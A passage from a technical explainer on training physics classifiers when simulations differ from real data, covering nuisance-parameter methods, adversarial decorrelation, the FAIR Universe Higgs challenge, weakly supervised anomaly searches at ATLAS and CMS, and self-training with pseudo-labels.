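Between 0.2 and 1 PeV, there are five to seven times as many candidates as expected. Dzhappuev and colleagues do not claim to have found gamma rays, because the simulation may be inaccurate near the lowest energies the array can detect. Without true labels, it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the extra candidates are gamma rays or hadrons.

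They therefore report upper limits, including the strictest published limits on the flux at individual energies above 1 PeV. Some errors do less harm to an upper limit than to a measurement. If the true background is higher than estimated, the limit is weaker than it could have been, but still valid. An error in the share of gamma rays that pass the cut is more serious. If real gamma rays pass less often than simulated ones, the limit is too strict. Aligning real events with simulated protons does not test this share, and no sample of known gamma rays exists at these energies to check it.

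## Training against known simulator uncertainties

Feature alignment uses real data to detect where a simulator is wrong. Physicists often already know which simulator settings are uncertain. For example, a telescope's mirrors may reflect slightly less light than simulated. Physicists can vary these settings and train a classifier to work despite the variation, without using any real data in training. An uncertain setting, written $z$ below, is called a nuisance parameter because it affects the data but is not what anyone wants to learn.

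### Domain randomisation

The simplest approach, called domain randomisation in robotics, is to vary the simulator's settings at random during training. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, deliberately unrealistic textures. They reasoned that if the simulated images varied enough, real ones would look like another variation. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

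*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) writes the method as ordinary training on a loss averaged over the irrelevant settings. In the notation used here,

$$L(f)=\mathbb E_z\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\mid z}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

If an object's texture is unrelated to its position, a network that relies on texture does badly on this average, so training pushes it to ignore texture. Designers can also vary physical settings. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes a robotic hand controller that worked on the physical hand after training in a simulator where the designers randomised the size, mass and friction of objects.

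The range of variation still has to be chosen well. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that engineers usually calibrate the simulator against the real system first, so that random variations around the calibrated simulator can cover real conditions.

### What averaging loses

Physicists do much the same when they train on a mixture of events simulated at several values of $z$. With equal numbers of signal and background events, the ideal classifier then gives an event the score

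$$s(x)=\frac{\mathbb E_z\,p(x\mid z,\text{signal})}{\mathbb E_z\,p(x\mid z,\text{signal})+\mathbb E_z\,p(x\mid z,\text{background})}.$$

Suppose the telescope's mirrors are equally likely to be clean or dusty. At a certain image brightness, the probability densities for gamma rays and hadrons are 4 and 1 with clean mirrors, and 1 and 4 with dusty mirrors. Averaged over the two states, both densities are 2.5, so a classifier trained on both states can't use this brightness to separate gamma rays from hadrons and gives a score of 50%. A classifier given the state of the mirrors would give 80% when they are clean and 20% when they are dusty.

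The mirrors stay in the same state for a whole night, so thousands of images analyzed together may reveal that state. If the mirrors changed unpredictably from one image to the next, 50% would be the best possible answer.

### Giving the classifier the nuisance parameter

Ghosh, Nachman and Whiteson (2021), in *Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics*, therefore give the classifier $z$ as an extra input. In training, $z$ is the value used to simulate each event. The ideal score becomes

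$$s(x,z)=\frac{p(x\mid z,\text{signal})}{p(x\mid z,\text{signal})+p(x\mid z,\text{background})}.$$

Nobody knows $z$ for the real data, so physicists fit it together with the quantity they want. This is usually the signal strength $\mu$, the amount of signal relative to what theory predicts. For each candidate $z$, they compute the scores of all real events and count the number $N_j$ in each range of scores, or bin. Simulation at the same $z$ predicts $s_j$ signal and $b_j$ background events there. The fit minimises

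$$\sum_j\big[\mu s_j+b_j-N_j\ln(\mu s_j+b_j)+\ln N_j!\big]+\frac{(z-z_0)^2}{2\sigma_z^2},$$

where $s_j$, $b_j$ and $N_j$ all depend on $z$. The last term represents earlier knowledge that $z$ is about $z_0$, give or take $\sigma_z$. For each $\mu$, physicists keep only the best-fitting $z$, a step called profiling. The values of $\mu$ that fit nearly as well as the best one form the confidence interval.

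Ghosh, Nachman and Whiteson illustrate the gain with two round clouds of points, one of signal and one of background. Their centres lie on opposite sides of a circle, and $z$ is the angle of the line between them. The best classifier measures position along that line. When the true angle is 90 degrees, a classifier built for 45 degrees captures only $\cos 45°\approx 71\%$ of the separation, and its AUC falls from 0.978 to 0.924. A classifier given the true angle stays at 0.978. When fitted to data generated at 90 degrees, either classifier could be used to rule out 45 degrees, but only the one that took $z$ as an input could distinguish 90 degrees from 0.

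They also measured a Higgs signal in simulated collisions where the energy scale of tau leptons (heavy relatives of the electron) was uncertain. At all three scales tested, the classifier with $z$ as an input gave intervals as narrow as those of a classifier trained at the true scale, while the ordinary classifier did so only at the scale it was trained on. However, they built the fit's predictions and its "observed" data from the same simulated events, which made the test easier than a real measurement.

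The simulator does not have to run at every possible value of the parameter. *Deep Learning From Four Vectors* (2022) describes an experiment in which a network took the mass of a hypothetical particle as an input. The network performed equally well at 1,000 GeV whether or not its training data included that mass.

### When less dependence is better

Fitting $z$ works well when the data contain enough information about it and the simulator describes its effects correctly, but it complicates the analysis. Physicists who only want to apply a cut and count the events that pass may do better with a classifier that depends less on $z$.

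Suppose a sample contains 300 signal events and 10,000 background events, and the expected background is known exactly. The signal significance is then $300/\sqrt{10{,}000}=3$ standard deviations. A cut that keeps half the signal and 4% of the background leaves 150 and 400 events, which raises the significance to 7.5. But if the share of background passing the cut is uncertain by 20%, the expected background is uncertain by 80 events, and the significance falls to $150/\sqrt{400+80^2}\approx1.8$, which is lower than the 3 obtained without the cut.

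### An adversary that predicts the nuisance parameter

Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, train a classifier whose scores have the same distribution at every $z$. Statisticians call such a quantity a pivot. The method resembles domain-adversarial training, but its adversary never sees real events. It sees only the classifier's score for a simulated event and tries to predict the $z$ used to simulate that event. The two losses are

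$$L_f=\mathbb E\big[-\ln p_f(y\mid x)\big],\qquad L_r=\mathbb E\big[-\ln p_r(z\mid f(x))\big],$$

and training looks for

$$\min_f\max_r\;\big(L_f-\lambda L_r\big).$$

Training adjusts the adversary $r$ to reduce its loss $L_r$, and adjusts the classifier $f$ to classify well while keeping $L_r$ high. The weight $\lambda$ controls the tradeoff between accuracy and independence.

The proof that this works uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Against the best possible adversary, $L_r$ equals the uncertainty about $z$ that remains once the score is known, $H(Z\mid f(X))$. This can't exceed the initial uncertainty $H(Z)$, and reaches it only if the score carries no information about $z$. The classification loss $L_f$ can't fall below $H(Y\mid X)$, the uncertainty about the class that remains once the features are known. For $\lambda=1$, the objective is therefore at least $H(Y\mid X)-H(Z)$.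 A classifier that reaches this minimum is as accurate as possible without knowing $z$, and its scores are independent of $z$.

Often no classifier can do both. In the example with two clouds, a score that is exactly independent of the angle can't separate the classes at all, because changing the angle by 180 degrees swaps them. The training angles covered only 90 degrees, but for such clouds a score that is independent of the angle over part of the circle is independent of it over the whole circle. Ghosh, Nachman and Whiteson found no setting of the adversary that did well at both 45 and 90 degrees.

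Louppe and colleagues had more success with particle jets. Their classifier separated jets of W bosons from ordinary jets, and $z$ recorded whether the event included pileup, stray particles from about 50 other simultaneous collisions. They expected 1,000 ordinary jets and 100 W jets, and measured significance with a formula that accounts for the uncertainty in the background. Without an adversary, the significance peaked at about 7, whether they trained on events without pileup or on a mixture. It reached 7.8 with $\lambda=10$, but was lower with $\lambda=500$ because the classifier had lost too much accuracy.

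### Pythia, Herwig and Sherpa

Pileup has a clear physical meaning, and a simulator can switch it on and off, but many theoretical uncertainties come from approximations in the simulator itself. For example, nobody can calculate from first principles how fragmentation turns quarks and gluons into the particles that a detector records, so the simulators Pythia and Herwig use different approximate models of it. Physicists often run both and treat the difference between the results as the uncertainty.

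Ghosh and Nachman (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*, tested what happens when an adversary removes this difference. They trained one network on Pythia events to separate W jets from ordinary jets using seven features, such as the jet's mass and measures of how clearly it has two prongs. They trained a second network on events from both simulators, with an adversary trained to identify from the network's score which simulator had produced each jet. The adversary also received the jet's true class, so it could detect differences within each class. They then applied both classifiers to jets from a third simulator, Sherpa, which had not been used to train either one.

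With the cut set to keep 10% of W jets, the ordinary network's background rejection (one divided by the share of ordinary jets that pass) differed by about 40% between Pythia and Herwig. The adversarial network reduced that difference to about 20%, but the gap between Pythia and Sherpa was nearly the same for both networks. The adversarial network also rejected less background overall.

As an invented example, suppose the background rejection depends on two properties of fragmentation. Pythia and Herwig model the first differently, which changes the rejection by 40%. They model the second in the same wrong way, which causes a 30% error. A physicist who uses the difference between the simulators as the uncertainty would quote 40%, enough to cover the error. Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to the first property and reduces the difference to 20%. The training data doesn't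 vary the second property, so the error can remain at 30%, more than the 20% the physicist would now quote.

The difference between the simulators was only a rough estimate of the error, and training to reduce it made it less reliable. The same concern applies to Clavijo and colleagues' two simulations, which differed by only 0.3% after alignment. Adding Sherpa to the training would not resolve this, since a fourth model could differ from all three.

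### Missing higher-order corrections

Ghosh and Nachman's second example involves a continuous parameter. Particle physicists calculate collision rates as a series of ever smaller corrections and stop after the first few terms. The truncated result depends on an arbitrary number called the factorisation scale, which would drop out of the full calculation. By convention, physicists halve and double the scale and estimate the missing terms from the resulting change.

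Englert, Galler and colleagues (2018) had already used an adversary against this uncertainty in *Machine Learning Uncertainties with Adversarial Neural Networks*. They trained it to predict the scale from a classifier's score in simulated Higgs events, so that the classifier would avoid kinds of events where the theory is unreliable.

Ghosh and Nachman tested whether such training reduces the real error by using only the first term of the series, called leading order, for training and the next term as a check. They trained classifiers to separate single top quarks from W bosons produced with jets. They trained the adversary to predict the scale, which they varied from half to twice its usual value by reweighting simulated events.

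| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Background rejection, keeping 10% of top quarks | about 75 | about half as much |
| Change when the scale varies | baseline | smaller by a factor of 2 or more |
| Change when the next term is included | about 15% | about the same or larger |

The scale was no longer a reliable indicator of the missing term. Ghosh and Nachman advise against removing a classifier's dependence on theory uncertainties until physicists know the complete set of nuisance parameters behind them. They give the same warning about classifiers that take such parameters as inputs, because fitting the scale to data doesn't supply the missing terms either.

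### The FAIR Universe Higgs challenge

Researchers had tested most of these methods on different datasets, which made the methods hard to compare. *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* (Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, 2025) describes a common test, the FAIR Universe competition at the NeurIPS 2024 machine learning conference. Entrants had to measure the signal strength of Higgs bosons decaying into two tau leptons. They received 280 million simulated collisions with 28 features each, the true labels, and a program that could distort the data in six ways. The organisers then tested the entrants' methods on unlabelled samples, called pseudo-experiments, with unknown distortions and a true signal strength between 0.1 and 3.

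Each pseudo-experiment represents about two weeks of data from the Large Hadron Collider. At a signal strength of 1, it contains on average 1,015 Higgs events and about 1.05 million background events, mostly from Z bosons. For the last three distortions, the table also gives the spread as a number of events.

| Distortion | What it changes | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Tau energy scale | Measured momentum of taus that decay into hadrons | 1% |
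| Jet energy scale | Measured momentum of jets | 1% |
| Soft missing energy | Random noise in the momentum missing from the event | varies, with an upper limit |
| Top-quark background | Number of events with two top quarks | 2%, about 880 events |
| Two-boson background | Number of events with two W or Z bosons | 25%, about 950 events |
| Total background | Number of background events of all kinds | 0.1%, about 1,050 events |

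A change of 0.1% in the total background is as large as the expected signal. Counting events alone can't measure the signal, so a method has to find regions where Higgs events are more concentrated.

Entrants reported an interval that should contain the true signal strength 68.27% of the time. The score rewarded narrow intervals with the right coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value:

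$$\text{score}=-\ln\big[(w+0.01)\,f(c)\big].$$

Here $w$ is the average width and $f(c)$ is a penalty factor that depends on the coverage $c$. It is 1 if the coverage is within two standard errors of 68.27% and rises steeply outside that range, faster when the intervals are too narrow than when they are too wide. With 100 pseudo-experiments, the factor is about 15 at a coverage of 50% and about 8 at 86.5%, which is equally far from 68.27%.

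Two entries tied for first place. A team from the Institute for High Energy Physics in Vienna (HEPHY) built a model of how likely each event is at any signal strength and any setting of the distortions. The full method is in Benato, Giordano and colleagues (2025), *Unbinned inclusive cross-section measurements with machine-learned systematic uncertainties*:

1. Train a classifier on undistorted events to give the probabilities of the four processes (Higgs, Z boson, top quarks and two bosons), and calibrate these probabilities carefully.
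2. For each process, train further networks to predict how the density of events at $x$ changes with the two energy scales and the missing-energy noise.
3. Rescale the backgrounds to allow for the three uncertain event counts.
4. Fit the signal strength and all six nuisance parameters to the pseudo-experiment together.

Using each event individually, instead of counting events in bins, made the expected interval 20% narrower.

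The other winner, Ibrahim Elsharkawy, used a method described by Elsharkawy and Kahn (2025) in *Contrastive Normalizing Flows for Uncertainty-Aware Parameter Estimation*. A normalising flow is a network that learns a probability density. Theirs learns a density that is high for one class and low for the other, by minimising

$$-\ln p(x_{\text{signal}})+c\,\ln p(x_{\text{background}}),$$

where $c$ here sets the strength of the contrast. Elsharkawy found that the resulting scores changed little under the distortions. A classifier received them as extra features and trained on 1,000 mixtures with random distortions. A fit to its scores then estimated the signal strength and both energy scales. To get an interval, Elsharkawy simulated many experiments at each true signal strength, recorded the spread of the estimates, and kept the true values for which the actual estimate would not be unusual.

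Both winners fitted nuisance parameters to the data, although the second also trained over a range of distortions. The third-place entry, by Yota Hashizume, used decision trees to predict the nuisance parameters from averages over each pseudo-experiment.

| Entry | Score on the public leaderboard | Score in the final evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| HEPHY | 0.878 | −0.582 |
| Elsharkawy | 0.823 | −0.576 |
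| Hashizume | 0.179 | −2.16 |

The public leaderboard used 1,000 pseudo-experiments and the final evaluation 100,000. Benato, Bhimji and colleagues plot the coverage for each true signal strength but give no overall figure for the winners. The fall in the winners' scores may reflect a stricter penalty. If the standard error was computed for all 100,000 pseudo-experiments together, it was 0.15 percentage points. Overall coverage about half a point from the target would then be enough to explain the fall, assuming the interval widths stayed the same. Coverage errors could still be larger at particular signal strengths. The entrants also cut off their intervals at 3, the highest signal strength in the competition, which narrowed them in a way that would not be possible in a real measurement.

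The challenge doesn't test how these methods handle a distortion that isn't on the list. The entrants had the program that produced all six distortions, so they knew the form of each but not its size. Benato, Bhimji and colleagues call these distortions "known unknowns" and say the competition's main limitation is that it included no unexpected biases.

### When reality lies outside the simulated range

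All these methods require the real data to match the simulator at some setting within the range used in training. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) calls a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the real process. This can happen even when an uncertainty has been identified, because the assumed range may be too narrow, or the parameter representing it may change the simulated data differently from how the real effect changes real data.

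The fit can look normal even when the analysis leaves out a distortion that mimics the signal. *Silent coverage failures in rare-event searches and a degeneracy index* (2026) studies a search that counts events. The expected background is 3 events, and each unit of signal strength adds 12, so a true strength of 0.25 gives 6 events on average. The omitted distortion adds or removes 2.4 events, the same effect as changing the signal strength by 0.2. The count alone can't distinguish the two, so the intervals contain the true value less often than they should. Including the distortion as a nuisance parameter restored the coverage but widened the intervals, and this can only be done for distortions that someone has thought of.

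*Many Wrongs Make a Right* (Alvarez, Benevedes and colleagues, 2026) combines many biased simulations of the signal and the background, fitting a separate weight for each to the data, together with the share of signal events. These weights can vary independently, whereas ordinary nuisance parameters allow only certain combinations of simulations. In one version the weights can also be negative, which lets the model extrapolate beyond the original simulations. In tests on a toy problem and on simulated pairs of Higgs bosons, the method greatly reduced the bias and gave well-calibrated uncertainties. However, Alvarez and colleagues made the biased simulations by distorting the target data, and real simulation errors may be harder to correct. Some combination of the simulations must still reproduce the real signal and the real background separately, although the wider range of models makes this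 condition easier to meet.

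## Training on real data with impure labels instead of simulations

If no setting of a simulator reproduces reality, a classifier can learn from real events instead. Nobody knows the true classes of those events, but physicists can often collect two real samples that contain the classes in different proportions, such as events from the On and Off regions of the sky. Labeling each event by its sample avoids the mismatch between simulation and reality but introduces label noise.

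### Why mixed samples give the right ranking

Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, train an ordinary classifier to tell two mixed samples apart, then use its score to separate the classes. Suppose a share $f_1$ of the first sample and a smaller share $f_2$ of the second are signal, and the rest is background. Let $p_S(x)$ and $p_B(x)$ be the densities of the two classes. The best way to rank events is by the likelihood ratio $L=p_S/p_B$, because no other ranking lets through less background for the same share of signal. The best way to tell the two samples apart is to rank events by the samples' own likelihood ratio,

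$$L_M=\frac{f_1p_S+(1-f_1)p_B}{f_2p_S+(1-f_2)p_B}=\frac{f_1L+1-f_1}{f_2L+1-f_2}.$$

Its derivative with respect to $L$ is

$$\frac{dL_M}{dL}=\frac{f_1-f_2}{(f_2L+1-f_2)^2},$$

which is positive because $f_1>f_2$. An event with a higher $L$ therefore always has a higher $L_M$, and both ratios put the events in the same order. Nobody has to know the proportions, only which sample contains more signal.

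Impure labels are a form of class-conditional noise. For example, two samples of equal size with 80% and 20% signal have the same composition as a balanced dataset with 20% of its labels flipped at random.

Metodiev and colleagues tested the method on simulated quark and gluon jets, using five features such as the number of particles in the jet and its width. A network trained on 150,000 jets from two mixed samples, one with 80% quark jets and the other with 20%, did about as well as one trained on pure samples. They made the mixed samples by combining pure ones, which guaranteed that quark jets looked the same in both.

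### What the ranking leaves open

The score does not give the probability that an event is signal. With signal shares of 80% and 20%, an event with $L_M=2.85$ has $L=9$, but with shares of 75% and 0%, it has $L=3.5$. If the classes were equally common where the classifier is used, the probability of signal would be 90% in the first case and 78% in the second.

Nor does the score show how much signal and background pass a given threshold. Metodiev and colleagues suggest measuring this on two smaller samples with known proportions. If $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_B$ are the shares of signal and background that pass, then a share

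$$f_i\,\varepsilon_S+(1-f_i)\,\varepsilon_B$$

of sample $i$ passes. Suppose 66% of the 80% sample and 24% of the 20% sample pass. Solving the two equations gives $\varepsilon_S=80\%$ and $\varepsilon_B=10\%$. If the first sample really contained only 70% signal, the right answers would be 91% and 7%. The proportions may still have to come from a simulation, but for jets, physicists often know them better than they know the jets' internal structure.

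Training also requires more data when the mixtures have similar proportions of signal. Suppose half of the signal and a tenth of the background have a certain feature. The feature's frequency differs by 40 percentage points between pure samples, by 24 points between mixtures with 80% and 20% signal, and by only 0.8 points between mixtures with 51% and 49%. Since random errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting the difference as clearly as in pure samples takes about 3 times as many events with the 80% and 20% mixtures and 2,500 times as many with the 51% and 49% mixtures.

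### Gamma rays from the Crab Nebula

Pfahler and colleagues used On/Off labels to train classifiers on five nights of FACT observations of the Crab Nebula. Of the 757,993 recorded events, 4,332 were in the On region and 17,229 in the five Off regions. The Off regions averaged 3,446 events each, about 886 fewer than the On region. Roughly a fifth of the On events, which were labelled "gamma ray", were therefore gamma rays from the Crab.

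Background events should look nearly the same in both samples because the telescope records all six regions at once, the regions lie at the same distance from the centre of the camera, and a different one becomes the On region every 20 minutes. The classifiers used 22 features, including the shape of the image and the number of pixels that recorded light.

Geometry fixes the noise rate for hadrons at about 1/6, but without the rate for gamma rays, nobody can compute the corrected threshold directly. Pfahler and colleagues instead choose the threshold that maximises the significance of detection. If $N_{\text{on}}$ and $N_{\text{off}}$ events pass, the significance according to a formula that Li and Ma published in 1983 is

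$$\sqrt{2N_{\text{on}}\ln\!\left(\frac{1+\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{on}}}{N_{\text{on}}+N_{\text{off}}}\right)+2N_{\text{off}}\ln\!\left((1+\alpha)\frac{N_{\text{off}}}{N_{\text{on}}+N_{\text{off}}}\right)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the On area divided by the total Off area, which is 1/5. If the On region has exactly its expected share of events, $N_{\text{on}}=\alpha N_{\text{off}}$, both logarithms are zero, so the significance is zero too. Astronomers usually require a significance of at least 5 standard deviations (5σ) to claim a detection.

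The first row of the table uses the real counts. The counts in the other two rows are invented.

| Threshold | On events | Off events | Background expected in On | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,332 | 17,229 | 3,446 | 13.2σ |
| Moderate | 1,000 | 1,750 | 350 | 24.8σ |
| Strict | 150 | 50 | 10 | 18.2σ |

A low threshold lets in too much background, and a high one discards too many gamma rays. One can also use the known geometry to estimate how many gamma rays pass. At the moderate threshold, the excess falls from 886 to 650, so about 73% of the gamma rays pass, along with about 10% of the background. This holds only if gamma rays in the On and Off regions look alike, which is doubtful for faint images.

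The next table compares the classifiers. The thresholds maximise the significance, except in the row that uses estimated noise rates. Each forest averages the outputs of 100 decision trees.

| Training data | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 simulated events | 24.7σ | 26.3σ |
| 2,000 simulated events | 21.7σ | 22.3σ |
| On/Off labels | 24.3σ | 26.3σ |
| On/Off labels, threshold from estimated noise rates | 24.3σ | 26.4σ |

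The forests trained on real data did as well as the standard simulation-trained one. The differences of about 0.1σ are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The comparison slightly favours the On/Off labels, because the table shows the best of several tree depths, chosen by the same significance used in the comparison. With shallower trees, the On/Off forest in the third row reached 25.3σ.

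Pfahler and colleagues then tested whether the method can produce a detection when there is no signal. They removed the On region, relabelled one of the Off regions as On and trained again. The average significance was at most about 0.3σ. A low significance is therefore a sign that the labels carry no usable signal. To keep memorised events from inflating the result, they scored each event with a model that had not trained on it.

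Bunse (2022) cautions in *Machine Learning for Acquiring Knowledge in Astro-Particle Physics* that the significance is only a heuristic once it has been used to choose the threshold. The formal test applies to the true numbers of gamma rays, which the classifier's predictions only approximate.

Bunse also measured how much it helps to know one noise rate, the one that a telescope's geometry provides, using 27 ordinary datasets with one rare class and artificial label noise. He used the F1 score, which combines the share of positives found with the share of positive predictions that are right. When the threshold came from the formulas of Menon and colleagues, the average score was 0.310 with neither rate known, 0.425 with one known and 0.433 with both, so knowing one rate gave most of the benefit.

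In another study with FACT, Bunse trained classifiers on 91 hours of Crab observations and applied them to other data, including data from two active galaxies, Markarian 421 and Markarian 501. Testing on different sources shows whether a classifier has learned to recognise gamma rays in general. Bunse reports that classifiers trained on On/Off labels outperformed the standard classifier trained on simulations.

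### When the classifier learns the wrong difference

The proof assumes that each class has the same feature distribution in both samples. Metodiev and colleagues point out that this is not quite true of real jets. Physicists would take a quark-rich sample from collisions that produce a Z boson and one jet, and a gluon-rich sample from collisions that produce two jets. The rest of the collision affects a quark jet, so it looks slightly different in the two samples.

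When signal is rare, a small difference between the backgrounds of the two samples can outweigh the difference due to signal. Suppose the first sample contains 1% signal and the second none. Half of the signal and 10% of the background in both samples have feature A, so A appears in 10.4% of the first sample and 10% of the second. Feature B never occurs in signal, but occurs in 11% of the background in the first sample and 10% in the second. B therefore appears in 10.9% of the first sample and 10% of the second, so the classifier treats B as stronger evidence of signal than A, and would do so more consistently with more data.

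This problem especially affects searches for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists compute the combined mass of two jets in each collision. Ordinary collisions produce a smoothly falling distribution of masses, while an unknown particle that decays into two jets would add a bump at its mass. To find a bump too small to see, physicists can train a classifier to distinguish events in a narrow mass window from events in the sidebands, the ranges just above and below it. If the particle exists and its mass falls in the window, the window contains more of its events than the sidebands do.

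But jets from heavier pairs also tend to have more momentum, which affects many of their other features. A classifier can therefore recognise events from the window even if they are all background. Keeping the events with the highest scores then creates a bump where there is no particle.

*Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) demonstrated this on simulated background. Selecting events with such a classifier strongly distorted the mass distribution. When CMS reweighted the training jets so that their momenta had the same distribution in the window and the sidebands, the mass distribution of the selected events again followed a smooth curve.

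### A search with a separate background sample

The ATLAS experiment, also at the Large Hadron Collider, avoids comparing the window directly with its sidebands. The ATLAS Collaboration (2025), in *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics*, searched for particles with masses between 2.6 and 5.0 TeV, using seven overlapping windows. The procedure for each window was:

1. Build a background sample for the window, in two alternative ways. The first reweights simulated events in the window, using density ratios that a classifier learned in the sidebands. The second learns how the features change with mass and adjusts real sideband events to match the masses in the window.
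2. Train a classifier to tell real events in the window from this background sample. Its features are the masses of the two jets and up to two measures of how many prongs each jet has.
3. Score each real event with a classifier that did not train on it, and keep the top 10% or 2%.
4. Repeat the training from ten random starting points and take the median number of selected events in each mass bin.
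5. Fit a smooth curve to the selected sideband events, extend it across the window and compare it with the number of events there.

Step 3 prevents a classifier from turning chance clusters in its training data into an excess. Step 4 helps because classifiers with different starting points tend to select different kinds of events unless a real signal leads most of them to select the same kind. Step 5 partly protects against errors in the background sample, since the expected count comes from the curve. ATLAS considers such errors more likely to weaken the search than to create a false excess.

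Before examining the results, ATLAS ran the whole procedure on three kinds of test data that should contain no visible signal:

- **Real collisions at other angles.** These have a larger angular separation between the jets than the search allows, and ordinary background should dominate them.
- **Simulated background.** A generative model trained on the simulation enlarged this sample.
- **Diluted real data.** ATLAS took a small random fraction of the search data, in which any signal would be too weak to notice, and trained a generative model on it to produce a full-sized sample. When the physicists added an artificial signal that gave a 3σ excess, diluting and enlarging the data removed it.

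A window passed if the median significance and the spread of significances were both below 1σ on every test. ATLAS excluded the lowest-mass window of the original eight because it failed. The masses of the individual jets depend on the mass of the pair differently in that window, which made the background harder to model. For the other windows, ATLAS used the diluted data to estimate any remaining bias, which was at most 0.5σ, and subtracted it wherever that lowered the significance.

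The largest excess was 1.26σ, so the search found no evidence of a new particle. The first window had a deficit of up to 2.98σ, which did not appear in the test data. Chance or an error that the tests missed could have caused the deficit.

ATLAS also added simulated signals to the real data, each strong enough to give 3σ if the background were known perfectly. Most came out above 3σ, but some did not. As input features, jet masses and a measure of two-prong structure worked for the widest range of signals. Adding a measure of three-prong structure brought no clear improvement, even for particles that decay into three quarks. CMS found that a feature sensitive to bottom quarks improved performance on signals containing bottom quarks but hurt it on other signals.

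### Finding top quarks without labels

CMS tested the method on a known particle, the top quark, because a search that finds nothing can't show that the method would detect a real particle in real data. Pairs of top quarks made up about 1% of the collisions in the relevant mass range. A jet containing all of a top quark's decay products has a mass of about 175 GeV.

CMS randomly labeled one jet in each collision as the first and the other as the second. Collisions whose first jet had a mass between 105 and 220 GeV formed the signal-rich sample, and the rest formed the comparison sample. CMS gave the classifier only the second jet. In background collisions, the features of the two jets are mostly unrelated, so the second jet should look the same in both samples. When a collision produces a pair of top quarks, each jet comes from a top quark, so second jets from top quarks are also more common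 in the signal-rich sample.

CMS trained on half of the data and selected the 0.1% of collisions in the other half with the highest scores. Top quarks then stood out in the mass distribution of the first jet, with an estimated significance above 10σ. Requiring signs of a bottom quark in the first jet raised the initial share of top-quark pairs to 2.5% and improved the classifier.

CMS also compared these classifiers with a network trained on labelled simulations, scoring each by the share of signal it kept divided by the square root of the share of background it kept. The best classifier trained on real data scored only about 15% lower. The comparison used simulated events, which may have favoured the network trained on simulations.

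The result depended on the choice of window. A window from 145 to 250 GeV also worked, but one from 65 to 150 GeV, which excludes the top-quark peak, produced a classifier that could not find top quarks at all. Physicists looking for an unknown particle don't know where its peak is, so they have to repeat the training for many windows.

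## Self-training, and label noise combined with distribution shift

Unlike training on two mixed samples, self-training needs only one sample of unlabelled real events, because a classifier trained on simulations supplies the labels:

1. Train a classifier on labelled simulated events.
2. Let it predict the class of every real event. These predictions are the pseudo-labels.
3. Keep the events whose predictions have a confidence above some threshold, such as 95%.
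4. Train a new classifier on them as if the pseudo-labels were true, then return to step 2.

DivideMix and CA2C used pseudo-labels to replace suspect labels. Here the real events have no other labels.

It isn't obvious why step 4 should change anything. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, write it as

$$\theta'=\arg\min_{\theta'}\frac1n\sum_i\ell\big(f_{\theta'}(x_i),\,\hat y_\theta(x_i)\big),$$

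where $\hat y_\theta(x_i)$ is the class that the old classifier predicts for event $i$. The old classifier already fits every one of these labels. Multiplying all its weights by a large number reduces the loss further and leaves each prediction as it was, so the "new" classifier can be the old one. Self-training therefore needs some other pressure, such as a penalty on large weights or a rule that slightly altered copies of an event must get the same label.

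### How simulator mismatch turns into label noise

Suppose a single feature measures how patchy a telescope image is. In the simulation, gamma rays have an average patchiness of −2 and hadrons of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two classes are equally common. The best threshold is 0, which misclassifies 2.3% of events. On real nights, extra light from the sky adds 1 to the patchiness of every image. The best threshold is now 1, but the classifier still uses 0. It labels 16% of the gamma rays as hadrons and 0.1% of the hadrons as gamma rays, so 8% of the pseudo-labels are wrong.

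The error rate is 8%, compared with 40% and 50% in earlier experiments, but about 85% of the errors fall between 0 and 1, a range that contains only 8% of the events.

| Patchiness | Pseudo-label | Classifier's confidence | Share of these labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | gamma ray | 88% | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | hadron | 73% | 95% |
| 0.5 | hadron | 88% | 88% |
| 0.75 | hadron | 95% | 73% |
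| 1.5 | hadron | 99.8% | 12% |

The odds that a pseudo-label just past the old threshold is wrong are $e^{\alpha D^2/\sigma^2}$ to 1, where $D$ is the distance between the class averages, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\alpha D$ is the shift along the line between the averages. With $\alpha=1/4$, $D=4$ and $\sigma=1$, the odds are about 55 to 1.

Yi and colleagues (2023), in *When Source-Free Domain Adaptation Meets Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved the general result for two such bell-shaped classes. They call label noise bounded if every example's label is more likely right than wrong by some fixed margin. Pseudo-labels can violate this condition, because for any error rate below 100%, a large enough shift creates a region where the pseudo-labels are wrong at least that often. "Source-free" means that the trained classifier is adapted without access to the data it learned from.

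Most remedies for ordinary label noise fail on this kind of noise. In Zhu and colleagues' terms, the relative signal strength is zero for every event between 0 and 1, so more data of the same kind doesn't help. Yi and colleagues prove that robust losses fail as well. Estimating a noise matrix is also difficult, because the old classifier gives all events with the same features the same pseudo-label. The recorded posterior is therefore always 0 or 1, and a search for anchor points would yield an estimated error rate of zero. *De-Confusing Pseudo-Labels in Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes a method that learns a noise matrix for pseudo-labels, but a single matrix assigns one error rate to all gamma rays, when only the patchier ones are mislabelled.

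The confidence threshold in step 3 helps if the shift is small. When the sky light adds 1 to the patchiness, a threshold of 95% lowers the share of wrong labels from 8% to 2.5% among the pseudo-labels it keeps. If the sky light adds 4 instead, a typical gamma ray has a patchiness of 2, and the classifier gives it a 99.97% probability of being a hadron. The threshold then lowers the share of wrong labels only from 49% to 47%.

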